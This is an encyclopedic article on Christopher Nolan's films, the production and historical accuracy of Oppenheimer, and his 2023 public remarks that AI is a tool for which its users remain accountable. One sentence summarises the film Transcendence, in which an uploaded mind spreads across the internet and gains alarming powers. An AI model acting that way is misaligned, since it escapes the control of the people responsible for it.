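# Christopher Nolan: Film Career and Public Statements on Artificial Intelligence

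## From University College London to large studio films, 1990–2020

Sir Christopher Nolan (born 1970) is a British and American film director whose work includes three films about Batman, *Inception* (2010) and *Interstellar* (2014). His degree is in English, not computer science. He comes up in discussions of AI risk, the possibility that artificial intelligence causes serious harm, because he made *Oppenheimer* (2023), about the physicist who led the building of the atomic bomb, and spoke about AI while promoting the film. Since 2025 he has also been president of the Directors Guild of America, the union of US film and television directors. His fame gives his remarks a wide audience. The box-office analyst Paul Dergarabedian told Fortune (2026) that filmgoers rarely name the director as their reason for buying a ticket, and that Nolan is one of the few exceptions.

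### Learning without film school

As a boy, Nolan shot silent Super 8 film in cartridges that lasted two and a half minutes, which left little room for plot. In *A Life in Pictures* (2017), a public interview at BAFTA, the British film academy, he recalled that he would find an interesting image and then another to put after it. He counts himself lucky to have started in what amounted to silent cinema. Film schools later turned him down. His father advised him to get a degree in a "real subject", so he studied English at University College London (UCL) and graduated in 1993.

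Nolan told Hilpern (2016), in an interview for UCL's alumni magazine, that he chose the college because he wanted to be in London, near the film business, and liked the idea of studying English. He denies the often-repeated story that he chose it for its editing suite and 16 mm cameras. The student film society did have a couple of cameras, a Steenbeck (a table for running and cutting reels of film) and a system for synchronising sound, all kept in a windowless basement under the Bloomsbury Theatre. On his first day he met Emma Thomas, a history student. They ran the society together and later married, and she has produced all his features.

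Nolan explained the society's finances in a 2024 interview, BFI's *Christopher Nolan*. The students hired Hollywood films two or three months after their West End openings, showed them in the 400-seat theatre at reduced prices, and spent the profits on their own 16 mm shorts, which Nolan and Thomas produced over the summers. There were no teachers, and older students showed younger ones how things worked. Graduates who helped teach them could keep using the equipment, as Nolan did for several years.

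### How each film paid for the next

*Following* (1998), his first feature, is a black-and-white thriller about an unemployed writer who trails strangers through London. Nolan paid for it out of his wages and shot it at weekends over a year, with university friends in the leading parts. To save film stock, he rehearsed each scene until he could use the first or second take. He had noticed that very cheap films have an eerie quality even when their makers don't want it, so he chose a story that it would not spoil.

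*Following* took a long time to attract attention, and Nolan wrote *Memento* while he waited. When festival audiences liked *Following* and people asked what he would do with more money, he could hand them a finished script. Like *Memento*, *Following* tells its story out of order, so a financier who doubted that the new script would work could watch the earlier film.

The director Steven Soderbergh, an early champion of *Memento* (2000), then helped Nolan move on to *Insomnia* (2002), a Warner Bros. remake of a Norwegian thriller, with Al Pacino. Its success persuaded Warner Bros. to trust him with Batman. Nolan told the BFI that in 2003 studios gave directors more freedom on a property like Batman than on films built around big stars, which they managed closely. He thinks studios have since tightened their control over franchises too.

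Nolan also limited the number of people making decisions. He and the designer Nathan Crowley spent months building models in Nolan's garage before they hired a design department, and with no staff to pay, they could take their time. They showed the studio a model of the Batmobile with the screenplay of *Batman Begins* (2005) so that executives could see the tone he had in mind. The second Batman film came out three years after the first, and the third four years after that, a pace he doubts any studio would now allow.

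Between his Batman films, Nolan made *The Prestige* (2006), about rival stage magicians, and *Inception*. He had had the idea for *Inception* for many years, and Warner Bros. found the script challenging. But Nolan had directed *The Dark Knight* (2008), which took a billion dollars, and the studio had already had a hit with another strange film, *The Matrix* (1999). A few weeks into editing, Nolan and his editor, Lee Smith, feared that they had made a very expensive art film that no audience would follow.

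The figures below come from Variety India's *Can 'The Odyssey' Become Christopher Nolan's Biggest Box Office Triumph?* (2026), which credits the grosses to the database Box Office Mojo.

| Film | Budget | Worldwide gross | Gross as a multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Following* (1998) | $6,000 | $126,000 | 21 |
| *Memento* (2000) | $9m | $43m | 4.8 |
| *Insomnia* (2002) | $46m | $114m | 2.5 |
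| *Batman Begins* (2005) | $150m | $376m | 2.5 |
| *The Prestige* (2006) | $40m | $110m | 2.7 |
| *The Dark Knight* (2008) | $185m | $1,008m | 5.4 |
| *Inception* (2010) | $160m | $865m | 5.4 |
| *The Dark Knight Rises* (2012) | $250m | $1,085m | 4.3 |
| *Interstellar* (2014) | $165m | $791m | 4.8 |
| *Dunkirk* (2017) | $100m | $550m | 5.5 |
| *Tenet* (2020) | $205m | $365m | 1.8 |

The totals are fairly reliable. The ten films before *Tenet* grossed about $4.9 billion on combined budgets of $1.1 billion. Boxoffice Pro's *Box Office Rewind* gives close to $4.8 billion for the same films, on about the same budget, and later re-releases probably account for much of the difference. The individual budgets are less certain. Nolan has said he spent $4 million on *Memento*, less than half the sum in the table, and The Numbers' *Christopher Nolan*, a page in another box-office database, gives $224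 million for *Tenet*.

Boxoffice Pro cites an industry rule of thumb that a film succeeds financially when it grosses twice its budget. Only *Tenet* fell short. It opened in the United States in September 2020, while cinemas in New York and Los Angeles were closed because of the pandemic. It was also Nolan's last film for Warner Bros., because he broke with the studio over its streaming plans.

*Dunkirk* (2017), about the evacuation of Allied troops from France in 1940, perhaps best shows how Nolan kept the studios' confidence. He and Thomas start with what they think they can sell, work back to a budget, and take that to the studio. For *Dunkirk*, they had to sink several ships on a budget of about $100 million. Scott Fisher, who ran the special effects, suggested that when a torpedo struck, the water should come in and the lights go out. When Thomas wondered whether they should have asked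 for more money, Nolan said that even with more money he would not want the lights on.

### Telling stories out of order

*Memento* follows Leonard Shelby, who has been unable to form new memories since an attack on him and his wife, and who hunts her killer using notes, instant photographs and tattoos. Nolan's brother Jonathan told him the story on a drive from Chicago to Los Angeles. Christopher wanted to put the viewer in Leonard's position, and eventually realized he could do this by reversing the order of events, because viewers who have not yet seen what happened earlier know as little about it as Leonard does.

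The film has two strands, one in colour and one in black and white. Each colour scene ends where the colour scene shown before it began, so this strand moves backwards in steps, although time runs normally within each scene apart from the opening shot. Between these scenes Nolan places short black-and-white ones, mostly of Leonard talking on the telephone in a motel room, which run in chronological order. If there were only six scenes, numbered in the order they happen, with 1 to 3 in black and white and 4 to 6 in colour, the viewer would see them in the order 1, 6, 2, 5, 3, 4. The strands meet at the end, when Leonard photographs a man he has just killed and the black and white turns to colour as the picture develops. The film therefore ends in the middle of the story, where Leonard, who knows that he will forget, deliberately leaves himself a false clue that will send him after another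 man.

Nolan wrote the script in this order from page one because he had found with *Following* that cutting up a chronological draft meant a lot of rewriting. He shot the film in twenty-five and a half days. He refused to let anyone reassemble the scenes chronologically, though he suspects Thomas secretly did for some of the crew.

Nolan says this looked radical in 2000 because television had pushed films toward chronological order. Studios counted on selling their films to broadcasters, so a viewer who got up to pay for a pizza had to be able to follow the story afterward. Home video removed that need by letting viewers pause. Nolan admits that he has never researched the theory, and it cannot be the full explanation, since Nicolas Roeg and other directors he admires were already breaking up chronology in the television era.

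*Inception* does something similar with speed. During a flight, a team of thieves enters a business heir's dream to plant an idea in his mind. To reach deep enough, they must enter a second dream within the first, and a third within the second. A sedative makes the mind run twenty times faster at each level. Ten hours of sleep on the aircraft therefore become 200 hours (a little over eight days) in the first dream, 4,000 hours (about five and a half months) in the second and 80,000 hours (about nine years) in the third. The characters round these to a week, six months and ten years.

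The editing of the last hour follows this arithmetic. In the first dream, a van carrying the sleeping team falls from a bridge. Ten seconds there would last three minutes and twenty seconds in the hotel of the second dream and about sixty-seven minutes in the snow of the third, so Nolan can keep cutting back to a van that has hardly moved while the others fight, climb and argue. Viewers can follow the action without doing the sums, as long as they understand that the same moment lasts longer in each deeper dream.

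*Dunkirk* was not science fiction, but Nolan again intercut different timescales, here a week on the beach, a day on a small boat and an hour in a fighter aircraft. He modelled the script on the Shepard tone, an auditory illusion in which several notes an octave apart rise together. The highest fades out as a new low one fades in, so the pitch seems to rise forever. Nolan staggered the three strands in the same way, so that one peaks while the next is building.

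### Practical effects and IMAX film

In *Inception*, a van rolls over in the first dream, which shifts gravity in the second, and two men fight along the walls and ceiling of a hotel corridor. Nolan's crew built a rotating corridor for the scene. Stanley Kubrick had used rotating sets in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Nolan added a track that let the camera travel the length of the corridor, and a second, upright corridor where actors could hang on wires. Joseph Gordon-Levitt did almost all of the fight himself.

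Nolan uses practical effects, which a crew stages physically in front of the camera, in all his large films. For *The Dark Knight* he wanted an articulated lorry to flip end over end in a city street. For months the effects team offered him a minivan, then a slightly larger van, and he kept refusing until a stuntman drove a real lorry down the street and flipped it. He told the BAFTA audience that everything else in his films is a watered-down version of the original idea.

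He shot that film's action scenes on IMAX, a very large film format that captures far more detail than ordinary film. The frame is so tall that lights hung above a street at night would have been in shot, so the cinematographer, Wally Pfister, lit the fronts of the buildings instead. On *Dunkirk*, the camera, which Nolan compares to a microwave oven with a lens on the front, would not fit in the cockpit of a Spitfire. Pfister's successor, Hoyte van Hoytema, spent months with the camera company Panavision on lenses that used prisms and mirrors to film round corners. The crew also disguised a Romanian two-seater plane as a Spitfire, with an actor in front and the real pilot behind, while Nolan waited on the runway for it to return.

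In interviews, Nolan repeatedly gives two reasons for taking such trouble. Actors react better to something they can see, and audiences learn to see through tricks. He told the BFI that the most lifelike computer-generated creature of one decade looks ridiculous in the next. He is also attached to photographic film for its own sake, and says that he and Thomas were instrumental in keeping Kodak from ending its production around 2014. He still uses computer graphics, and for *Interstellar* he commissioned some of the more ambitious work of that kind in cinema.

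### The black hole in *Interstellar*

*Interstellar* sends astronauts through a wormhole, a hypothetical shortcut between distant regions of space, to planets near a giant black hole named Gargantua. Kip Thorne, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology who won a Nobel Prize in 2017, was an executive producer. In May 2013 Nolan asked him and the London effects company Double Negative to work out what such a black hole would look like up close. Thorne and three co-authors described the method in *Gravitational Lensing by Spinning Black Holes in Astrophysics* (James, von Tunzelmann and colleagues, 2015).

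A black hole gives off no visible light of its own, so a camera sees a dark shadow surrounded by light from other objects, bent by gravity. Thorne wrote step-by-step instructions for tracing that light, tested them in Mathematica, and passed them to Double Negative, whose programmers turned them into a faster program. For each point in the picture, the program traces light backwards from the camera through curved space until it reaches either the distant stars or the disk of hot gas circling the hole.

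The program traces a thin bundle of light rays for each pixel. Astrophysicists usually trace single rays, but on an IMAX screen, with 23 million pixels in every image, that would make stars flicker as the camera moved. Each bundle is circular at the camera, and gravity squeezes and stretches it into an ellipse on the sky. The program adds up all the light from inside the ellipse and smooths the joins between neighbouring bundles.

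The bending produces the image's best-known feature, the glowing arch over the shadow. The disk is flat, but light from the top of its far side, which the hole would otherwise hide, curves up over the hole and down to the camera. Light from the underside curves beneath the hole. Nolan told the BAFTA audience that he had wanted this sort of accident, something no designer would have thought to draw.

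Nolan simplified the black hole, Gargantua, for the screen. To slow time as much as the plot requires, it must spin at very nearly the maximum rate. At that rate its shadow is flat on one side and the disk sits off centre. Nolan and the effects supervisor, Paul Franklin, thought this would confuse a mass audience, so they cut the spin to 0.6 of the maximum for the pictures. They also left out the Doppler effect. One side of the disk moves towards the camera at about 0.55 of the speed of light and the other moves away, which multiplies the frequency of their light by roughly 1.5 and 0.4. Brightness changes with the cube of that factor, so the approaching side would have been about 53 times as bright as the other, or (1.5 ÷ 0.4)³. It would have looked blue and dazzling, and the receding side almost black.

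James and colleagues openly acknowledge these choices and include the lopsided image that a real observer would see. They claim no new astrophysics for the disk, which Double Negative's artists designed to be unusually cool so that the astronauts could plausibly survive near it. Their new results are about how the stars appear when the camera is close to a fast-spinning black hole. They found that the same stretch of sky can appear three times in one band beside the hole's shadow and eight times in the next.

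A second paper by the same four authors, *Visualizing Interstellar's Wormhole* (2015), turned the film into exercises for students of relativity. Three numbers determine the wormhole's shape, and Nolan chose its final form by looking at what the camera would see as those numbers varied. This time the equations produced little more than concentric circles, and the artists added texture from footage of Icelandic glaciers. The team finished many of these images before shooting began so that the crew could project them outside the spacecraft's windows for the actors to see.

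### Technology and responsibility before *Oppenheimer*

Nolan's films featured dangerous inventions well before he made one about the atomic bomb. In *The Prestige*, the inventor Nikola Tesla builds a magician a machine that copies whatever stands in it, but advises him to destroy it. The magician uses it at every performance, drowning one copy of himself each time.

*The Dark Knight* treats the subject most fully. To find the Joker, Batman secretly turns every mobile phone in the city into a listening device that also maps its surroundings by sound. Lucius Fox, who runs Batman's company, calls this wrong and too much power for one person. Batman replies that he has given control of the machine to Fox alone. Fox agrees to use it once, but says he will not stay at the company while it exists. When the Joker is caught, Fox types in his name, as instructed, and the machine destroys itself. The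 solution is neat but rather easy, because the operator could not be bribed or frightened, the emergency has a clear end, and the city's people never learn that their phones were used.

Restraint works less well in *The Dark Knight Rises*. Bruce Wayne has built a fusion reactor that could give the city clean power, but he shuts it down after a physicist publishes a way to turn such a reactor into a bomb. He keeps the reactor, and a terrorist seizes both it and the physicist.

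Artificial intelligence plays a small and mostly friendly part in these films. The robots in *Interstellar* have adjustable settings for humour and honesty, and one of them, TARS, lets itself fall into the black hole to collect data that may save humanity. The film's main liar is a human astronaut. *Transcendence* (2014) is darker. In it, the wife and friend of a dying AI researcher copy his mind into a computer, which then spreads across the internet and gains alarming powers. Pfister directed the film, and Nolan was an executive producer but did not write it, so it is poor evidence of Nolan's views on AI at the time.

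*Tenet* comes closest to his later subject. People in a ruined future want to use a weapon that would reverse the flow of time for the whole world and wipe out everyone in the past. The scientist who invented it came to regret her work. She broke the device into nine parts, hid them in the past and killed herself so that nobody could make her build another. One character calls her "her generation's Oppenheimer" and recalls the fear at Los Alamos that the first atomic test might set off a chain reaction and engulf the world. Nolan told the BFI that he kept coming back to that moment when he talked to Universal's marketing staff about his next film.

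## Oppenheimer: how it was made, what it shows and what it won

### The move to Universal

On 3 December 2020, three months after *Tenet* opened in American cinemas, Warner Bros. announced that it would release all 17 of its 2021 films on its streaming service, HBO Max, the same day they opened in cinemas. Subscribers could watch each film for a month at no extra charge. Gilblom (2020), in *Warner Bros. to release all 2021 films on HBO Max*, noted that cinemas had traditionally had new films to themselves for up to three months, but that the pandemic had closed or nearly emptied many cinemas. None of the 17 films was Nolan's, but The Week's *Christopher Nolan blasts Warner Bros. over HBO Max deal* reported that he protested on behalf of other directors and stars, who he said had woken up to find themselves working for "the worst streaming service".

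Nolan took *Oppenheimer* to several studios, which he had not done with a film for some time. Universal won it over Sony, Paramount and Apple in 2021, according to Donnelly in *‘The Odyssey’ Anoints Christopher Nolan As Hollywood’s Most Powerful Director*. TechRadar's *Christopher Nolan's next film could see a significantly delayed streaming debut* lists the terms he reportedly asked for: a $100 million budget, the same amount for marketing, complete creative control and 20% of first-dollar gross, a share of the takings paid before the studio recovers its costs. He also reportedly wanted the studio to release nothing else for three weeks before or after the film, and to keep it in cinemas for at least 100 days. KCRW's *Universal will be the home of Christopher Nolan’s next project* gives 110 days. The film became available to watch at home after 123 days.

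The film's modest budget was part of a deal with the studio. Nolan and Thomas told BAFTA (2024) that when a subject is difficult, they offer to spend less than other film-makers would and ask the studio to market the film as if it had cost twice as much. They had made the same arrangement with Warner Bros. for *Dunkirk*. To save money on *Oppenheimer*, Nolan offered to shoot faster. He says he was bluffing, but his heads of department took him at his word, and he shot the three-hour film in 57 days. The designer, Ruth De Jong, built only the parts of the Los Alamos set that Nolan promised to film.

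### From biography to script

J. Robert Oppenheimer (1904–1967) was a theoretical physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. Its scientists designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War for the Manhattan Project, a secret American programme. Nolan first heard Oppenheimer's name as a teenager in 1980s Britain, in a Sting song about the Russians. When *Tenet* finished shooting, the actor Robert Pattinson gave Nolan a book of Oppenheimer's post-war speeches. The producer Charles Roven then suggested *American Prometheus* (2005), a biography of more than 700 pages by Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin.

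Nolan told Mecklin (2023), of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that a screenwriter's biggest hindrance is a lack of authority. Sherwin had spent 25 years researching the book, so Nolan could rely on its facts and write something more subjective. He read it a couple of times without taking notes, then thought for a long time about what had struck him.

Nolan had found a reference to Lewis Strauss about two-thirds of the way through. As chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Strauss arranged the 1954 hearing that ended Oppenheimer's government career. In 1959, scientists testified against Strauss at the Senate hearing on his nomination to the cabinet. Nolan read the records of both hearings. He told the screenwriting podcast Scriptnotes that he noticed Oppenheimer's lawyers and Strauss had both complained that nobody would give them a list of witnesses.

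The film cuts between these two hearings, and each leads into memories of earlier years. Nolan shows Oppenheimer's view in colour, under the title "Fission", and Strauss's in black and white, under the title "Fusion". An atomic bomb works by splitting heavy nuclei (fission). A hydrogen bomb also joins light ones (fusion) and can be far more powerful. Oppenheimer opposed building the hydrogen bomb after the war, while Strauss and the physicist Edward Teller pressed for it.

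Nolan wrote the script's colour scenes in the first person, using "I" or "me" where a script would normally have "Oppenheimer". The first page, for example, has "my eyes open, staring into camera". He drafted much of the first act in the usual third person and then changed only the pronouns, to avoid describing thoughts that no camera could show. The first person let him tell a subjective story without a voice-over. It also led people who normally skip stage directions to read them.

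The camera placement follows the same rule. In *Christopher Nolan on Oppenheimer* (Marcks, 2023), Nolan explains that he and van Hoytema placed the camera close to Oppenheimer in the colour scenes. In the black-and-white scenes, they placed it close to Strauss and filmed Oppenheimer through longer lenses. Kodak had to manufacture large-format black-and-white film for them. They shot the 1954 hearing in a room seven feet wide and the 1959 hearing in a grand chamber with balconies and flashbulbs.

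The film uses the two views to show one encounter twice. Early on, Strauss watches Oppenheimer talk to Albert Einstein beside a pond in Princeton. Einstein then walks past Strauss without a word, and Strauss spends years believing that Oppenheimer turned the scientists against him. The audience doesn't hear the conversation, which had nothing to do with Strauss, until the last scene.

### Staging the Trinity test

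The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, comes about two-thirds of the way through the film. Nolan had used computer graphics for a nuclear explosion in *The Dark Knight Rises*, and thought the result good but not frightening. For *Oppenheimer* he wanted practical effects. He showed the script to the visual effects supervisor, Andrew Jackson, before anyone else except Thomas, and Jackson spent months on experiments.

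Jackson and the special effects supervisor, Scott Fisher, combined magnesium flares, burning petrol and black powder. They filmed some very small reactions at varying speeds to make them look enormous, and set off large explosions in the desert at night while the actors watched from bunkers. Van Hoytema's crew lit the actors' faces with wireless LED lamps whose colours changed in time with the blast. Nolan had asked for only the parts of the bomb mentioned in the script, but his designers built all of it. He therefore filmed each stage of its assembly, which made the scene more suspenseful than he had planned.

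Griffith (2023), in *A Manhattan Project historian comments on ‘Oppenheimer’*, praises the film for showing the explosion's flash seconds before the roar and the blast wave reach the observers, a detail most films get wrong. He missed seeing the familiar mushroom cloud, which never forms on screen.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

People arguing about AI later brought up three parts of Oppenheimer's story: the fear that a test might ignite the atmosphere, the scientists' loss of influence over the bomb, and the 1954 hearing.

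Nolan came to the subject through a fear that physicists had early in the Manhattan Project, that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that fusion released heat faster than the air lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was near zero, and Emil Konopinski later checked the result. Nolan told Mecklin that the scientists could not completely eliminate the possibility and "went ahead anyway", which he called the most dramatic situation in history.

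That is accurate but can easily mislead. Physicists rarely call a probability exactly zero, so their refusal to do so does not mean they thought the danger was real. Griffith finds the film's emphasis on the debate excessive.

The film also has Oppenheimer take the alarming calculation to Einstein. He actually took it to Arthur Compton, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had put him in charge of designing the bomb, at Compton's summer cabin in Michigan. Becker Medical Library's *Oppenheimer*, an account from Washington University in St. Louis, dates the visit to July 1943. That is probably a year late, since Oppenheimer's group first discussed the problem in the summer of 1942. Griffith has never read of Oppenheimer discussing the calculation with Einstein. The subject lay outside Einstein's field, and such a talk would have been a serious breach of security.

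Nolan told The New York Times that he chose Einstein because he is the one people know. The change is understandable, but the real Oppenheimer reported a possible catastrophe to the man responsible for the work, while in the film he confides in an outsider who can do nothing about it.

The change also gives Nolan his ending. In the conversation by the pond, Oppenheimer reminds Einstein of their old fear of a chain reaction that would destroy the world, and says he believes they started one, meaning the arms race. Compton drew a similar comparison in a 1959 speech. Nolan later told the BFI that the despair of the last scene was dramatically necessary but somewhat at odds with the facts, because by his figures the number of nuclear warheads has fallen by almost 90% since 1967.

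### The scientists' influence over the bomb

In the film, Oppenheimer quickly loses his influence after the test succeeds. The army drives the bombs away from Los Alamos, and he waits for news. When he tells President Truman that he has blood on his hands, Truman calls him a crybaby. Nolan thinks the bomb briefly gave scientists a say in politics, and that the government removed Oppenheimer once he became inconvenient.

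The historian Alex Wellerstein regards this as the film's most misleading part. In *Fact, Fiction, and the Father of the Bomb* (2023), he writes that Oppenheimer was much closer to the decisions of 1945 than the film suggests. Oppenheimer took part in the discussion of targets and endorsed dropping the bombs on "urban areas" without warning. After Trinity, he even proposed a design change that would have produced more bombs from the scarce nuclear fuel. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, rejected the change for the first bombs.

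His influence also continued after the war. The first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, David Lilienthal, was a friend and ally. Oppenheimer lost some arguments, but Wellerstein does not consider him sidelined until 1953, when Eisenhower became president and made Strauss chairman. The film skips most of these years by jumping from 1945 to 1949.

In 1945, Oppenheimer had the politicians' attention and agreed with them. His warnings came later, and he then had several years to press them from inside the government. Wellerstein's objection matters because a viewer may instead conclude from the film that scientists wanted restraint and politicians ignored them.

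### The hearing of 1954

In 1953 a former congressional aide told the FBI that Oppenheimer was a Soviet spy, and Eisenhower cut him off from secret information. Oppenheimer challenged the decision. A security board of the Atomic Energy Commission heard evidence for 19 days and refused to restore his clearance. In June 1954 the commission also ruled against him, and he never worked for the government again. In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the commission's decision, citing a flawed process and evidence of bias.

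Mecklin writes that the records point to Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb, not disloyalty, as the main reason for the decision. Wellerstein agrees that Oppenheimer had offended powerful people on that question, but gives more weight to his admissions at the hearing that he had repeatedly lied to security officers and had kept up relationships, including sexual ones, with known or suspected communists while running Los Alamos. Both explanations could be true, since his enemies could have started the case for one reason and won it for another. Wellerstein credits Nolan with including the damaging admissions and not presenting Oppenheimer simply as a martyr.

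Kai Bird believes the case frightened later scientists away from politics. Nolan agrees that it had a chilling effect. He regrets that scientists now argue with governments in public, where they feel they must simplify, instead of giving expert advice in private.

### Other objections, and Nolan's answers

Many of the film's lines come straight from documents. The physicist Isidor Rabi's defence of Oppenheimer at the hearing includes words the published record left out until 2015. Other scenes rest on weak evidence. Oppenheimer's victory speech after Hiroshima, during which he imagines the crowd burning, comes from a single witness, Samuel Cohen, who disliked him and wrote it down decades later. Historians disagree about the poisoned apple that the young Oppenheimer leaves for his tutor. Griffith says it happened and only the choice of poison is uncertain, while Wellerstein suspects Oppenheimer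 may have exaggerated. Griffith traces Truman's "crybaby" insult to a letter Truman wrote almost a year after he met Oppenheimer.

In *Most important person who ever lived* (Overbye, 2023), Nolan defends the Truman scene as the moment when Oppenheimer loses his illusions. He calls the film a strong personal interpretation, not a documentary, but says it is much more accurate than people will imagine. That claim holds up better for individual lines and incidents than for the account of Oppenheimer's influence.

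Griffith also objects that the film shows very little of what the bombs did to Japan, where they killed as many as 200,000 people. When the scientists at Los Alamos look at photographs of the victims, the audience sees only Oppenheimer's face. Nolan's decision to stay with Oppenheimer's point of view explains why there are no scenes in Hiroshima, but it does not fully explain why the photographs are not shown, because Oppenheimer is in the room with them.

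*The Many Enigmas of Oppenheimer*, Cotte's (2023) review for The Nation, found that the film neither indicts nor vindicates its subject. Nolan seems to have intended this. He told Mecklin that Oppenheimer is "the ultimate Rorschach test" and that anyone who finds simple answers in the story is ignoring part of it. He says he does not make films to send a message, although he did want this one to remind people of the danger of nuclear weapons.

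### Box office, awards and honours

Universal released *Oppenheimer* on 21 July 2023, the same day Warner Bros. released *Barbie*. Warner Bros. had tried to win Nolan back the year before with a seven-figure payment for fees he had waived on *Tenet*, and Donnelly reports that people in the industry saw the choice of date as a provocation. *Oppenheimer* still grossed $983 million worldwide, nearly ten times its budget, according to the latest count in The Numbers' *Oppenheimer (2023)*.

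By September, *Oppenheimer* had passed *Bohemian Rhapsody* as the highest-grossing film biography. Bahr (2023), in *‘Oppenheimer’s’ near $1 billion haul cheers Hollywood intelligentsia*, reports that 25 North American screens showing it on IMAX film had by then earned about $20 million. That was roughly 6% of the film's North American takings, although it had opened in 3,610 cinemas. Nolan reportedly earned about $100 million, which is close to a fifth of the ticket sales left after cinemas keep their share of roughly half.

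At the Academy Awards in March 2024 the film won seven of the 13 prizes for which it had nominations, according to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *The 96th Academy Awards* (2024):

| Award | Winner |
|---|---|
| Best Picture | Emma Thomas, Charles Roven and Christopher Nolan |
| Best Director | Christopher Nolan |
| Best Actor | Cillian Murphy, as Oppenheimer |
| Best Supporting Actor | Robert Downey Jr., as Strauss |
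| Cinematography | Hoyte van Hoytema |
| Film Editing | Jennifer Lame |
| Original Score | Ludwig Göransson |

The directing award was Nolan's first Oscar. He lost the prize for adapted screenplay to Cord Jefferson's *American Fiction*, and the Academy did not nominate the film for visual effects. The Directors Guild of America, which he now leads, also gave him its award for the year's best feature. In 2024 he received a BFI Fellowship, the institute's highest honour. He was also knighted that year for services to film, and Thomas became a dame.

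## What Nolan said about AI in 2023, and the response

Nolan was worried about nuclear weapons when Mecklin interviewed him in May 2023, two months before *Oppenheimer* opened, and neither of them mentioned AI. When he began the script, one of his teenage sons had told him that nobody really worried about nuclear weapons any more. Then Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use them. He told Mecklin he was now most afraid of hearing people on both sides of politics treat small "tactical" nuclear weapons as acceptable, because he thought a war that destroyed the planet would probably start with one. By August he was telling an American radio audience that he had spent much of the film's press tour talking about AI.

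### The strikes and the press tour

OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, so interviewers were already interested in AI. The Hollywood strikes then made AI an issue in Nolan's own industry. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, had been on strike since 2 May, partly to limit the studios' use of AI in writing scripts. On 13 July the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also called a strike, partly over digital copies of performers. It was the first joint walkout since 1960, according to Becker (2023), in *‘Oppenheimer’ a warning to world on AI, says director Nolan*. Striking actors could not promote their films. The New York premiere of *Oppenheimer*, due on 17 July, did not take place, and much of the remaining publicity fell to Nolan.

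Nolan admitted to Terry Gross, the host of *Fresh Air* on American public radio, that he was in an awkward position. As a writer he belonged to a union on strike, but as director and producer he was contractually obliged to promote the film. He also thought it useful for a guild member to be heard. His answer about the strikes, in the transcript published by the public radio station WFDD, is mostly about pay. He said that companies had taken some advantage of changes in technology and that contracts had to catch up, especially in television.

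He had linked the strikes to AI more directly at a panel in New York in July. Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an ‘Oppenheimer moment’* reports that he said the labour disputes and the worries about AI had the same origin, because people who innovate with technology "have to maintain accountability".

### What he said, and what prompted it

Nolan discussed AI at length in the technology magazine WIRED in June. He was impatient with the sudden interest in it. He said that AI in weapons had been an obvious problem for years, but that few journalists had bothered with it until a chatbot could write their articles. DailyO's *Christopher Nolan draws parallels between AI and Oppenheimer in recent interview* also highlighted this complaint. Nolan said the greatest danger was the "abdication of responsibility".

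The New York panel followed a preview on 15 July, the day before the anniversary of the Trinity test. Chuck Todd, then presenter of NBC's *Meet the Press*, moderated. GameSpot's *Chris Nolan Talks "Terrifying Possibilities" Of AI* lists the other speakers as Kai Bird, Kip Thorne, the physicist Carlo Rovelli and Thom Mason, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Todd asked whether people would keep re-examining Oppenheimer as they learned more about quantum physics and the atom. Nolan said he hoped so, and brought up AI himself. He said that leading AI researchers "literally refer to this – right now – as their Oppenheimer moment", and look to history to learn what responsibilities scientists have when their inventions may have unintended consequences.

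Todd then asked whether people in Silicon Valley understood what AI might do. "They say that they do", Nolan answered, and he thought that was at least helpful. Weiss writes in *AI Innovators Are in the Middle of Their Own “Oppenheimer Moment”* that Nolan's biggest concern was that AI would enter the defence system and one day control nuclear weapons.

Agence France-Presse (AFP) published an interview with Nolan from Paris on 20 July. Its headline called the film a warning to the world about AI, but the remarks that SpaceWar reproduces are milder. Nolan again said that AI researchers spoke of an "Oppenheimer moment" and looked to the physicist's story for guidance. He called the story a cautionary tale that shows the dangers and offers no easy answers. Cillian Murphy, who was with him, said the 1940s were a moment in history and "this is one too".

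The *Fresh Air* interview appeared on 14 August (Michigan Public, 2023). Gross asked about a new study suggesting that fallout from the Trinity test reached 46 American states and parts of Canada and Mexico. Nolan called the later history of nuclear testing horrifying and blamed an incomplete understanding. He said the same thing was happening today and gave AI as his example. On at least two of these occasions, Nolan raised AI in answer to a question about something else.

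### The argument about accountability

Nolan never set out his view in one place, but his interviews together form a fairly coherent argument. He starts from the limits of prediction. The physicists at Los Alamos knew the theory of fallout to some degree, he told Gross, but in science "the real knowledge comes from experimentation". No one can know everything an invention will do until it is used. Its makers therefore cannot excuse themselves by saying that they did not foresee a result, since they knew in advance that they could not foresee everything. Nolan doesn't quite say this last part, but his argument needs it.

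Nolan also expects people to use AI to avoid responsibility for what they do, with worse results if the system is a weapon. He complained at the panel that people in his own business already used talk of algorithms this way, and that companies had spent 15 years using the word "algorithm", which means a set of steps for carrying out a task, without knowing what it meant. He said "we're doomed" if people accept that AI is "a separate entity" from whoever programs it and puts it to use.

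This is why Nolan objects to talk of AI as a kind of god. In *Christopher Nolan Reveals His Thoughts On The Dangers Of AI*, Thiessen quotes his argument from WIRED that endorsing the view of AI as all-powerful means endorsing the view that it can relieve people of responsibility. Nolan compared this to the old habit of making false idols. He also warned against making AI a legal person, as the law had done with corporations.

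Nolan concluded that AI is a tool and that the person who uses it must answer for it. He told WIRED that he was optimistic about it on those terms. He said machine learning, including the methods behind deepfakes, was a great step forward for visual effects, and he expected software trained on large numbers of images to become very good at showing how light falls on different materials. At the panel he called AI "already a very powerful tool" for effects. He did not plan to change his own methods much, but he would leave jobs such as removing safety wires from stunt footage to a computer. He also had a low opinion of AI as a judge of scripts, a view that SlashFilm's *Christopher Nolan Says AI Could Not Have Predicted Oppenheimer's Success* reports from a later interview with the film magazine Empire.

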